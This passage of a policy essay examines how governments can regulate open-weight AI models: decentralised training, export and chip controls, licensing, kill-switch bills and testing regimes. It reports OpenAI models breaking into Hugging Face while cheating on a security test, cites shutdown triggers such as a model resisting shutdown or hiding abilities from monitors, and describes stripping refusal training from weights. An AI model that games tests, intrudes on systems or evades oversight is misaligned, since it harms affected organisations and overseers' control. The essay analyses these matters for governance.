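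Nous Research has gone further with post-training. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company describes its 40-billion-weight Consilience run as proof that the technique worked and announces a shift towards performance. The shift made sense, because Lidin and colleagues found that a Consilience checkpoint scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve. Nous later post-trained Hermes 4.3 entirely over its network, starting from Seed-OSS-36B, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. In *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, Nous says the new model nearly matches the company's previous 70-billion-weight model at half the size.

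Both projects depended on a company publishing the weights of a model it had paid to train. Without such releases, decentralised developers would have to start from a model like Covenant-72B.

### Running a finished model

Running a published model on scattered machines is much easier than training a new one on them. Each machine downloads the model once and can then answer requests without communicating with the others. If a machine fails, the user can send the request to another. For models small enough to fit on one computer, such as Hermes 4.3, a decentralised inference network mostly matches users with computer owners willing to run the model for them.

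The largest models are harder to run because one machine can't hold them. A high-end gaming card might have 24 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 65 of them to store Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. Each card could hold part of the model and pass its results to the next, and Prime Intellect has generated training data over the internet in this way. But a language model writes one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every card before the model can start the next token.

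The median network delay among Pluralis's volunteers was 28 milliseconds. If each of 65 machines added that much, a token would take

65 × 0.028 ≈ 1.8 seconds

even if the calculations took no time at all. An answer of 100 words, or about 130 tokens, would take almost four minutes. Models that reason at length before answering could take hours. The network could serve other users while each one waited, and better software might reduce the delay, but few people would choose this over a hosted service unless they had a strong reason.

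They can also run the model on their own servers, a simpler option that Galaxy pointed out. Two of the eight-chip servers that Covenant's participants used have enough memory for all of Kimi K3, and together they rent for about $100 an hour. A company could keep such servers in its own office, without needing a large data centre or a decentralised network. Small private servers are therefore probably a more important option than decentralised networks for users of the best open models.

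Networks of ordinary devices exist, but they do lighter work. Comben (2026), in *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?*, reports that Acurast has signed up more than 335,000 smartphones, of which about 40,000 are fully active on an average day. Its co-founder says they match about 2,340 high-end servers in total, but phones have little memory, so the comparison doesn't show whether they could run a large model. Another project, Phase, plans to send simple requests to models on phones, but its users would still depend on models hosted by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for difficult tasks. Markus Levin, who co-founded a different decentralised network, told Comben that such projects should be judged by whether customers will pay for them, not by how many machines they have.

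### Does cheaper training matter more?

Decentralised training runs have so far stayed well below the main regulatory compute thresholds. Training Covenant-72B used about 1/20 of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 1/200 of California's threshold of 10^26. At the throughput calculated above, Covenant's network would need almost five years to reach the EU threshold and nearly 50 years to reach California's.

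The thresholds are also becoming less effective because better methods have reduced the compute that a very capable model requires. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. It did not need a decentralised network to do so.

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that better methods reduce that amount by two-thirds each year. After three years it would take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Covenant's network could then do the training in about 20 months, and a network five times larger could do it in four.

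But a developer with enough money wouldn't need the network. At the speed Covenant achieved per chip, about 1,400 rented chips could finish the job in two months, for roughly $13 million at the rental price Cruz quotes. Decentralisation would mainly help people who couldn't raise that sum or whom no cloud company would serve, while cheaper training would help everyone, including developers with no thought of avoiding a rule.

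Improvements that help small developers also help the leading companies, so small developers could build more capable models every year without getting any closer to the frontier. That may be acceptable if a rule is meant to cover whichever models are the most powerful. But if the rule is meant to stop anyone from building a model that could help make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter how far behind the frontier a developer is, and a fixed threshold will eventually be too high to cover every model with that ability.

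Decentralised training could still make it harder for governments to enforce rules on AI. Epoch expects efficiency gains to keep decentralised models from falling very far behind, and warns that this limits what rules enforced through large data centres can achieve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, concluded in 2026 that distributed training could weaken rules based on compute. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that such fears were overstated for frontier models, because only about a dozen companies own enough chips to train one, however many buildings they use. Their argument weakens as dangerous models need fewer chips.

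## What can governments still control after weights have been published?

A government that can't switch off a published model may still be able to limit who can run it, slow the development of the next one and punish people who misuse it. This is the main governance reply to the backfire argument. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) applies this reply to export controls, arguing that they can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The possible chokepoints differ a lot in what they can achieve, and none of them lets a government switch off a model that has already been published.

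### What nobody can undo

A published model has no "kill switch" (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*) because its developer can't recall downloaded copies. Keeping a copy is also cheap, since Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes fit on a disk that anyone can buy, but running the model takes very expensive chips. A government could therefore make K3 rare in everyday use without ever eliminating it.

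Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who hold the weights can remove this training. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this takes only minutes in some cases. In his example, Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI, told a Chinese model without safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that its answer was correct or that Yoon could have acted on it.

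MacCarthy points out that users can sometimes strip the safeguards from hosted models too, by training them further on their own examples. A host that notices can cut off the customer or withdraw the altered model, but nobody can do either with a private copy.

Hedlin hopes that American researchers will develop safeguards that are hard to remove. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also think that technical safeguards could help, along with new standards and a better-prepared society. Even if they are right, better safeguards would protect only new models, not the copies already in circulation.

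### How far behind are open-weight models?

How much these losses matter depends on how capable the downloadable models are. Researchers usually measure this as a lag, the time since the best hosted model reached the level of today's best open-weight model.

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, based on comparing Chinese models from mid-April with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Epoch AI has published several estimates, most recently in *Open-weight models*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes one by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and a campaigner for open models. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* gives two by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's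 AI testing centre. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, calculates how far behind each open-weight model was on its release date.

| Estimate | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, older figure | Overall ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Overall ability | 4 |
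| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability on release day | 2–6 |

Raschka's range starts lower partly because an open-weight model is closest to the hosted ones on the day it comes out. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model, so between two releases it averages

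lag on release day + half the time between releases

A developer that starts 95 days behind, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, and publishes a major model every six months will be about six months behind on average. Other developers' releases can shorten the lag in the meantime.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind hosted models on cyber skills than they are overall. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). This gap in scores could still reflect a short lag in time, because hosted models may have passed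 32% only a few months earlier.

The comparisons are also a poor guide to what people can run at home, because Mozilla compared models through hosted services, as Tom's Hardware notes. On a general index of ability, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla lists 64 or more chips for serving K3, though fewer are enough to hold the model.

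When a hosted model first becomes good at a dangerous task, its developer can restrict access while others prepare, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. If open-weight models lag hosted ones by six or seven months, people would be able to download a comparable model by October or November. Control over hosted models therefore gives defenders a few months, which helps only if they use the time to fix weaknesses.

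### Chips and large clusters

Chips are attractive to regulators because authorities can detect large clusters by their electricity use, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and developers can count the operations chips perform. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out this case and then examines which controls engineers could build.

Restricting chips can delay the next model, but it doesn't stop people from running one they have already downloaded and have the machines for. On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licences meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of that computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese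 AI model development* (2026). If each new model were still 95 days behind at release, Moonshot's average lag would rise from about six months to nine.

Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now have to wait until 2027. The model was already late before the new rule took effect, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at stopping other companies from training on their models' answers. Better design can make up for some missing chips. Instead of GLM-5.5, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, the company says, performs like a model three or four times larger.

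Chip controls also have gaps, though people disagree about their size. The November rule covers high-end chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies and their subsidiaries. The Commerce Department also blacklisted Megaspeed, a company it suspected of diverting chips to China. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that this would hardly affect the company because the listing left out a provision on chips made abroad. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers those chips.

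Governments could also make cloud companies check who is renting from them. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term, and notes that billing records already show how many chip-hours each customer uses. But a customer can hide by spreading the work among several companies. Meters built into the chips would be harder to evade, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common.

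Neither method would catch most individual misuse, because a single dangerous request needs so little computing power.

### The developer before release

Developers have full control over their weights until they publish them, so a government can achieve more before publication than afterwards. It can require tests, ask the developer to remove dangerous abilities or, in the extreme case, forbid publication.

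Several Chinese companies have recently become more careful about what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship model without publishing the weights. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems.

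Most of these changes came after the Chinese government proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. If the proposal caused them, the prospect of a strict rule led developers to publish less, the opposite of what the backfire argument predicts. But Z.AI acted before October, and Alibaba had previously kept flagship models private. Developers also had another reason to worry, because hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

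Removing an ability from a model offers more protection than training the model to refuse, because users have less to unlock. Someone with enough data and chips might still train the ability back in.

The main weakness of this chokepoint is that one careless developer can undo the work of the others. Suppose ten developers could each publish a model with some dangerous ability, and each has a 90% chance of deciding not to. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will publish is

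1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

A rule that binds all ten developers would work much better than voluntary caution, because they would no longer decide independently. Most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, so the Chinese government is better placed than the US government to impose such a rule.

Forbidding publication also stops every harmless use of a model. Dries Buytaert, who created the web software Drupal, would allow such a ban only if safeguards in products and rules about their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. In his essay *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), he otherwise prefers rules that target whoever controls a particular decision.

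### Repositories and hosting companies

If a government ordered a repository such as Hugging Face to delete a model, or only the versions with the safeguards removed, fewer people would come across the deleted files, and software that downloads them automatically would stop working.

But developers don't need a repository. Mistral distributed its first model in 2023 through BitTorrent. Anyone with a copy of K3 could do the same. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the download would take

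1.56 trillion bytes × 8 ÷ 100 million bits per second ≈ 125,000 seconds

or about 35 hours. This would put off someone who was merely curious, but hardly a criminal with a plan.

Hosting companies are a better point of control for the largest models, because few people own enough hardware to run them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act against misuse. A host can keep records, close accounts and screen requests with a separate filter. The host runs this filter outside the model, so it stays in place even if someone removes the safeguards from the weights.

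Giving orders to hosts works only if the host sells the model's answers. A company that only rents out machines can see how hard the chips are working, but may not know which model a customer is running or why. Hosts in other countries may not cooperate. As small models improve, more of the dangerous uses will be possible on a user's own machine, where there is no host for a government to give orders to.

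### Business customers

Governments can influence businesses fairly easily because businesses have lawyers, auditors and public contracts to think about. The National Law Review warns that American companies can break export law in how they use Chinese models. For instance, an engineer who pasted controlled designs into a service hosted in China might be exporting them. Running the weights on the company's own servers would avoid that problem, so the law already gives some businesses a reason to prefer a downloaded Chinese model to a hosted one.

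A government could go further and forbid companies to use certain models. This would leave the models' developers with less money to train their next models. Large American hosts, for example, could no longer pay Moonshot for the right to sell access to Kimi K3. But the ban would have little effect on criminals, who would ignore it.

It would also deprive defenders of a useful tool. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. Hugging Face tried to investigate using hosted models, but the models' safeguards interfered with the work because it involved real attack commands and the providers couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Uren describes how Hugging Face instead ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. With the model's help, staff worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, and no sensitive data left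 the company.

### People who cause harm

Governments can still punish someone who uses an open-weight model to commit a crime. Uren describes recent progress against Scattered Spider, a loose group of young hackers that the US Justice Department links to more than 100 break-ins and over $100 million in ransom payments. In July 2026, a British court sentenced two members to five and a half years each for their roles in an attack on Transport for London.

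That attack took place in 2024, and punishment took about two years, partly because the hackers were young. Allison Nixon, an expert on young cybercriminals, says that the FBI doesn't arrest juveniles, and that teenagers with little sense of the future are hard to deter. When a hacker lives abroad, police also depend on help from other countries.

Prosecution makes most sense for crimes such as fraud and ransom attacks, which do damage but leave time to catch the criminals and discourage others. It would be a poor defence against someone who used a model to start a pandemic, because the punishment would come too late and a person willing to do that might not care about prison.

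### Would a ban bind only the law-abiding?

People who think a ban on dangerous open-weight models is unenforceable say that American companies and researchers would obey a US ban, while criminals abroad would download the models anyway. Tony Peng, a reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication.

MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open weights but wants one for models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that governments outlaw guns and child abuse images even though some people ignore the law. A ban could be enforced against Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, leaving the model about as attractive to ordinary users as other material on the dark web. The gun comparison is weak because nobody can copy a gun for free. Illegal images are a better comparison because they are files, like model weights, and bans have made them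 harder to find without eliminating them. US sanctions had a similar effect on the crypto mixer Tornado Cash, which lost most of its users but kept running.

Peng and MacCarthy could both be right about who would obey, in which case they disagree about how much of the harm comes from determined people. Suppose 950 casual users and 50 determined ones would misuse a model, and a ban deters 90% of the casual users but only 10% of the determined ones. The number of people misusing it falls from 1,000 to 140. Total harm falls by 62% if each determined user does ten times as much harm as a casual one, but by only 23% if each does 100 times as much.

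These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a ban would reduce common scams and amateur hacking more than it would reduce biological attacks. A ban would also work better on a model that needs a rack of chips than on one that runs on a laptop, because even determined people would have to get hold of the hardware.

Whatever their benefit, such restrictions would harm defenders and small businesses. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to verify their users' identities, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Another article in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. That objection is strongest against a ban that covers only American developers. MacCarthy's rule would apply to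 every model on the US market, but he accepts that it could not easily reach companies and customers abroad, so he wants the US to seek an agreement with China.

### What Washington and Beijing did after July 2026

The announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led both governments to consider restricting open weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" after American officials accused Moonshot of copying American models. The Entity List is a US trade blacklist that restricts what people may supply to a company, so a listing would not by itself stop Americans from downloading the company's weights. More than 200 start-ups wrote to officials on July 22 to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. The letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and others followed two days later.

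The US government then left open-weight models out of its testing framework. The Straits Times reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, praised American open-source AI and said a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. American sanctions on Chinese AI companies were still only a possibility in October, and in November the administration tightened chip controls instead.

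China's commerce ministry reportedly held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July about export controls. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, discussed the talks in its *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, which describes a government trying to keep its models competitive while limiting security risks and retaining control.

The ministry published a draft on October 16. It would require a licence to export the core technology of some large models, including the weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

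- It took at least 10^26 FLOP to train. No Chinese model had done so by October 20, and the largest were at about a fifth of that.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or use.

Developers can choose how many weights a model has, so they could stay under the second limit. GLM-5.4 would be well under it, even if it is as capable as Z.AI says, though the restrictions might still cover it because of its place in the rankings. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) also says the restrictions would apply to models trained on "important data", which could narrow them considerably.

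The draft is milder on open weights than it first looks. It doesn't cover technology that is already public, and the Hong Kong outlet etnet reports that the ministry promised nearly automatic approval for open-source releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release by October 22, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is allowing the flow of open models while making clear that it can stop it.

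Companies have had to register such exports since the day of the announcement, as the law firm Akin explains in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The licensing rules were still a proposal on December 3, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

ChinaTalk points out that companies now have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final, because the rules won't cover technology that is already public. If companies rushed to publish for this reason, strict regulation would have backfired as the argument predicts. But the registration requirement makes early publication harder, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship model.

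The draft also exempts access through apps, websites and APIs, so a Chinese developer could avoid the licence by offering its model only as a hosted service. The United States gives developers the opposite incentive, because they can avoid a government review by publishing the weights. Both incentives are fairly weak while China approves open releases almost automatically and the American reviews are voluntary.

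### Would a US licence to publish violate free speech?

If the US government required a licence to publish weights, as China proposes to do, it would face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

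The closest precedents concern software. In the 1990s the United States required licences to export encryption programs, including by posting them online. In 1999 an appeal court ruled in *Bernstein* that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish his source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision. Another appeal court held in *Junger* in 2000 that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

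This reasoning is harder to apply to weights. A programmer can read source code and learn how it works, but a list of a trillion numbers means nothing to a human reader. However, researchers study weights with special tools, and developers share them partly to pass on what they have learnt.

Even if weights are speech, the government could argue that it is regulating what they do rather than any idea they express. That argument succeeded in 2001 in *Corley*, where an appeal court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order was aimed at what the program could do. The order was enforceable, but the program remained easy to find on other websites.

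In practice, Vagle's protections might resemble those the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, prove its case and allow a prompt ruling by a judge. A system that let officials delay publication indefinitely, or refuse it in a letter that gave no reasons, would probably fail that test.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic didn't settle whether weights are speech, because the company was selling access to a service and had no plan to publish the weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog is instead about whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Even if a court ruled that weights are speech, the government could still restrict chip sales and prosecute hackers, since neither depends on controlling what developers publish.

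## How should rules be designed if some developers may leave their reach?

A rule can drive some developers away and still reduce the total danger from AI. Suppose it cuts risk by a fraction *a* among developers who stay, while risk rises by a fraction *b* among those who leave. Let *d* be the leavers' share of the original risk. If total risk was 1 before the rule, afterwards it is

(1 − d)(1 − a) + d(1 + b) = 1 − a + d(a + b)

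The rule has reduced total risk if this is less than 1, which means

d < a / (a + b)

If risk falls by 40% among those who stay and doubles among those who leave, *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 1. The rule then helps if the leavers' share is below about 29%. If leaving made a developer ten times as dangerous, *b* would be 9 and the limit would drop to about 4%.

These percentages are shares of risk, not of developers. If each developer that left was already four times as dangerous as each one that stayed, the 29% limit would equal 9% of developers. If each was only a quarter as dangerous, it would equal 62%. Developers with small hosting businesses have the most reason to leave, but their models aren't always weak, as Kimi K3 showed.

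A rule can pass this test and still be worse than a milder one. Suppose a mild rule cuts risk by 40% among developers who stay and loses developers who account for 5% of the original risk, while a strict rule cuts it by 60% and loses 25%. With *b* at 1, total risk falls to 0.67 of its original level under the mild rule but only to 0.80 under the strict one.

The formula leaves out the benefits people lose when a rule delays or prevents useful products. It also treats risk as adding up smoothly, although one published model with a dangerous ability could undo most of the benefit of other developers' caution. Nor does it account for timing. A government that relaxes an overly strict rule can't recall the weights developers published while the rule was in force.

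Nobody has a good estimate of *d* for AI. Most new crypto rules had no detectable effect on trading, but AI developers may respond to rules differently from crypto traders. Lawmakers therefore have to choose a design without knowing how many developers it would drive away.

### Regulating uses instead of developers

A law against fraud applies whether the fraudster uses a downloaded model or a hosted one, so nobody can escape it by switching. This is an advantage of putting lighter duties on developers and stricter ones on harmful uses. Truth on the Market favours this approach. It points out that Washington's complaints about Moonshot concerned fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, which the government could pursue without restricting open weights.

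The same article disputes two claims by Dean Ball, who made the backfire argument in 2024 and now works for OpenAI. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in leading models, and predicted that a world dominated by them would end with the state providing AI. The Truth on the Market article says he misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right about investment, though, a move to open weights would delay useful models as well as more dangerous ones, and the break-even formula would overstate the harm from displacement.

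Rules on uses can be a heavy burden because there are so many users. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have made developers, distributors and business users write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. They think a company might have needed this paperwork just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

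They also object that some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. If training makes a model deceptive, its users probably can't detect the deception and may be its victims. Punishing misuse also comes too late when an attack has killed many people.

### Regulating large companies instead of models

Ball and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample wording would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. The figure is only an illustration, and they don't say how strict the duties should be.

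They compare AI developers to banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. But a failure elsewhere in a bank can make its products risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole company. Similarly, an AI developer might let a spy steal its training methods or use a faulty model to build the next one. Rules about each model's properties would miss some of these failures.

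Spending is also easier to track than training computation. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger models at coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It is also unclear which computation to count, since developers restart failed runs and use models to write training data for other models. If dangerous abilities triggered the rules instead, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

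This design could also weaken the incentive to publish a model's weights, because a company would have the same duties however it released the model. A company might try to avoid those duties by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such tricks would be obvious because so few companies develop frontier models.

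Their approach misses small developers. In the earlier example of cheaper training, a developer could rent enough chips to build a dangerous model for about $13 million. Such a developer would not count towards *d*, because it can't leave the reach of a rule that never applied to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they "do not have any very good answer" to dangerous models from behind the frontier. They write that restricting possession of such models might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect infrastructure from attack.

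Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Until then, a start-up could publish a very capable model without falling under the rules.

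### Testing open and hosted models alike

In his July 2026 reply to the open-weights letter, published on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei rejected a ban on open weights but wanted mandatory safety tests for both open and hosted models, with exemptions for weaker ones. He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks.

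Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has. He argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and that the worst model might be one that a Chinese company trains in secret for the army. So he also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale copying of American models. The tests address his second fear, that people will misuse powerful models or that the models will behave dangerously. He thinks test results should be used to judge whether open-weight models are riskier.

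Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI wanted a similar system, with compulsory tests before deployment based on what a model can do. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill from November that would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and the developer could release the model if the agency missed its deadline.

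The current voluntary framework slightly rewards firms for publishing their models. Equal tests would end that reward, because a review would cost a firm the same however it released its model.

But the same test may not treat open-weight and hosted models equally. Testing with safeguards on underestimates the danger of an open-weight model, because users can remove them, while testing with safeguards off overestimates the danger of a hosted model whose safeguards work. Anthropic's framework would judge each model as its developer deploys it, including its safeguards. This is reasonable, but a hosted model could then pass while an open-weight model with identical abilities failed. The rule could effectively ban publishing the weights of the strongest models, even though it allowed open weights in general. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open-weight models safer.

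Foreign developers are a further problem, because an American law can't force a company in China to submit its model for testing. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work.

### Limiting the power to shut models down

Some developers might stay if they could predict when a government would order a shutdown. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the June order against Anthropic had a plausible legal basis that fitted the case poorly. The weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a clear procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off.

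CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, points out that American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. A review gives a developer little security if the government can reverse the result in a day. Officials did have new information about a jailbreak, but there was no published standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a reversal.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, would give the Department of Homeland Security an explicit power to order shutdowns. Large developers would have to keep the ability to slow, restrict or stop their models. The department could order a shutdown only after certain incidents, such as a model resisting a shutdown, hiding an ability from its monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own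 AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a rival bill that Anthropic has drafted.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Homeland Security issues an order | The Commerce Department asks a federal judge to halt the model |
| When | After an incident, which could be unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs $100 million | When there is a foreseeable, near-term risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
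| Review | The company can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but must obey in the meantime | The judge decides whether to halt the model |
| Other agencies | The bill does not limit their powers | They could not suspend the model |

The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the House bill as a response to the June order and to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Neither case clearly fits the bill's text. In the first case, researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, and nobody reported that the model had resisted control or caused a disaster. The break-in began during a security test, and the bill excludes incidents that happen in structured testing. A court might decide, however, that the test ended when the models attacked another company. The bill would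 leave the Commerce Department free to use export controls again.

The House bill covers only companies that offer models through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company could therefore leave the bill's scope by publishing its weights and closing the service, but few companies would give up that much income to avoid an emergency power. Homeland Security could also change the definitions each year, taking into account how developers release their weights.

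Anthropic's draft gives developers more protection, but asking a judge first could delay action in an emergency. The company's June framework suggests a compromise in which the government could impose a temporary restriction that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Quick review of shutdown orders could affect whether a developer publishes its weights, even if it didn't make orders less common. In the earlier calculation, the small firm published its weights once the yearly chance of an order passed 8.3%. If faster review halved the firm's loss from an order, it would keep hosting until the chance reached 16.7%.

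Foreign customers would gain less from a fairer American procedure. The House bill lets the company appeal, but not a hospital in another country that relies on the model. That hospital would still depend on an American decision.

No power of this kind had become law by the start of December 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

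### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* accepts that many people will use open-weight models and proposes a way to make more of those models American. Leading American developers want to cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models, but antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. The think tank proposes protecting them from antitrust claims if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk assessment.

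The institute's case rests partly on the popularity of Chinese models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, they accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5% for American models. The institute attributes this gap to irregular American releases, which businesses can't plan around. It also cites a 2025 government evaluation in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on American ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as DeepSeek's models, so the weakness does not come from publishing weights.

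In the break-even calculation, this would mainly reduce *b*. People could still move to models that nobody can recall, but more of those models would have gone through a risk assessment. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because criminals could still remove the safeguards or choose a different model.

The institute admits that few models would suit the scheme. A release would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and not so advanced that it gave away the developer's valuable technology. If Chinese models are about six months behind the best hosted ones, an American company would have to publish something less than six months old to beat them. On that schedule, a model like Mythos, which Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release in April 2026, would have been due for publication by October. The risk assessment could block it,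 but then the company would keep its antitrust protection while the public got a weaker model or none.

### Agreements between countries

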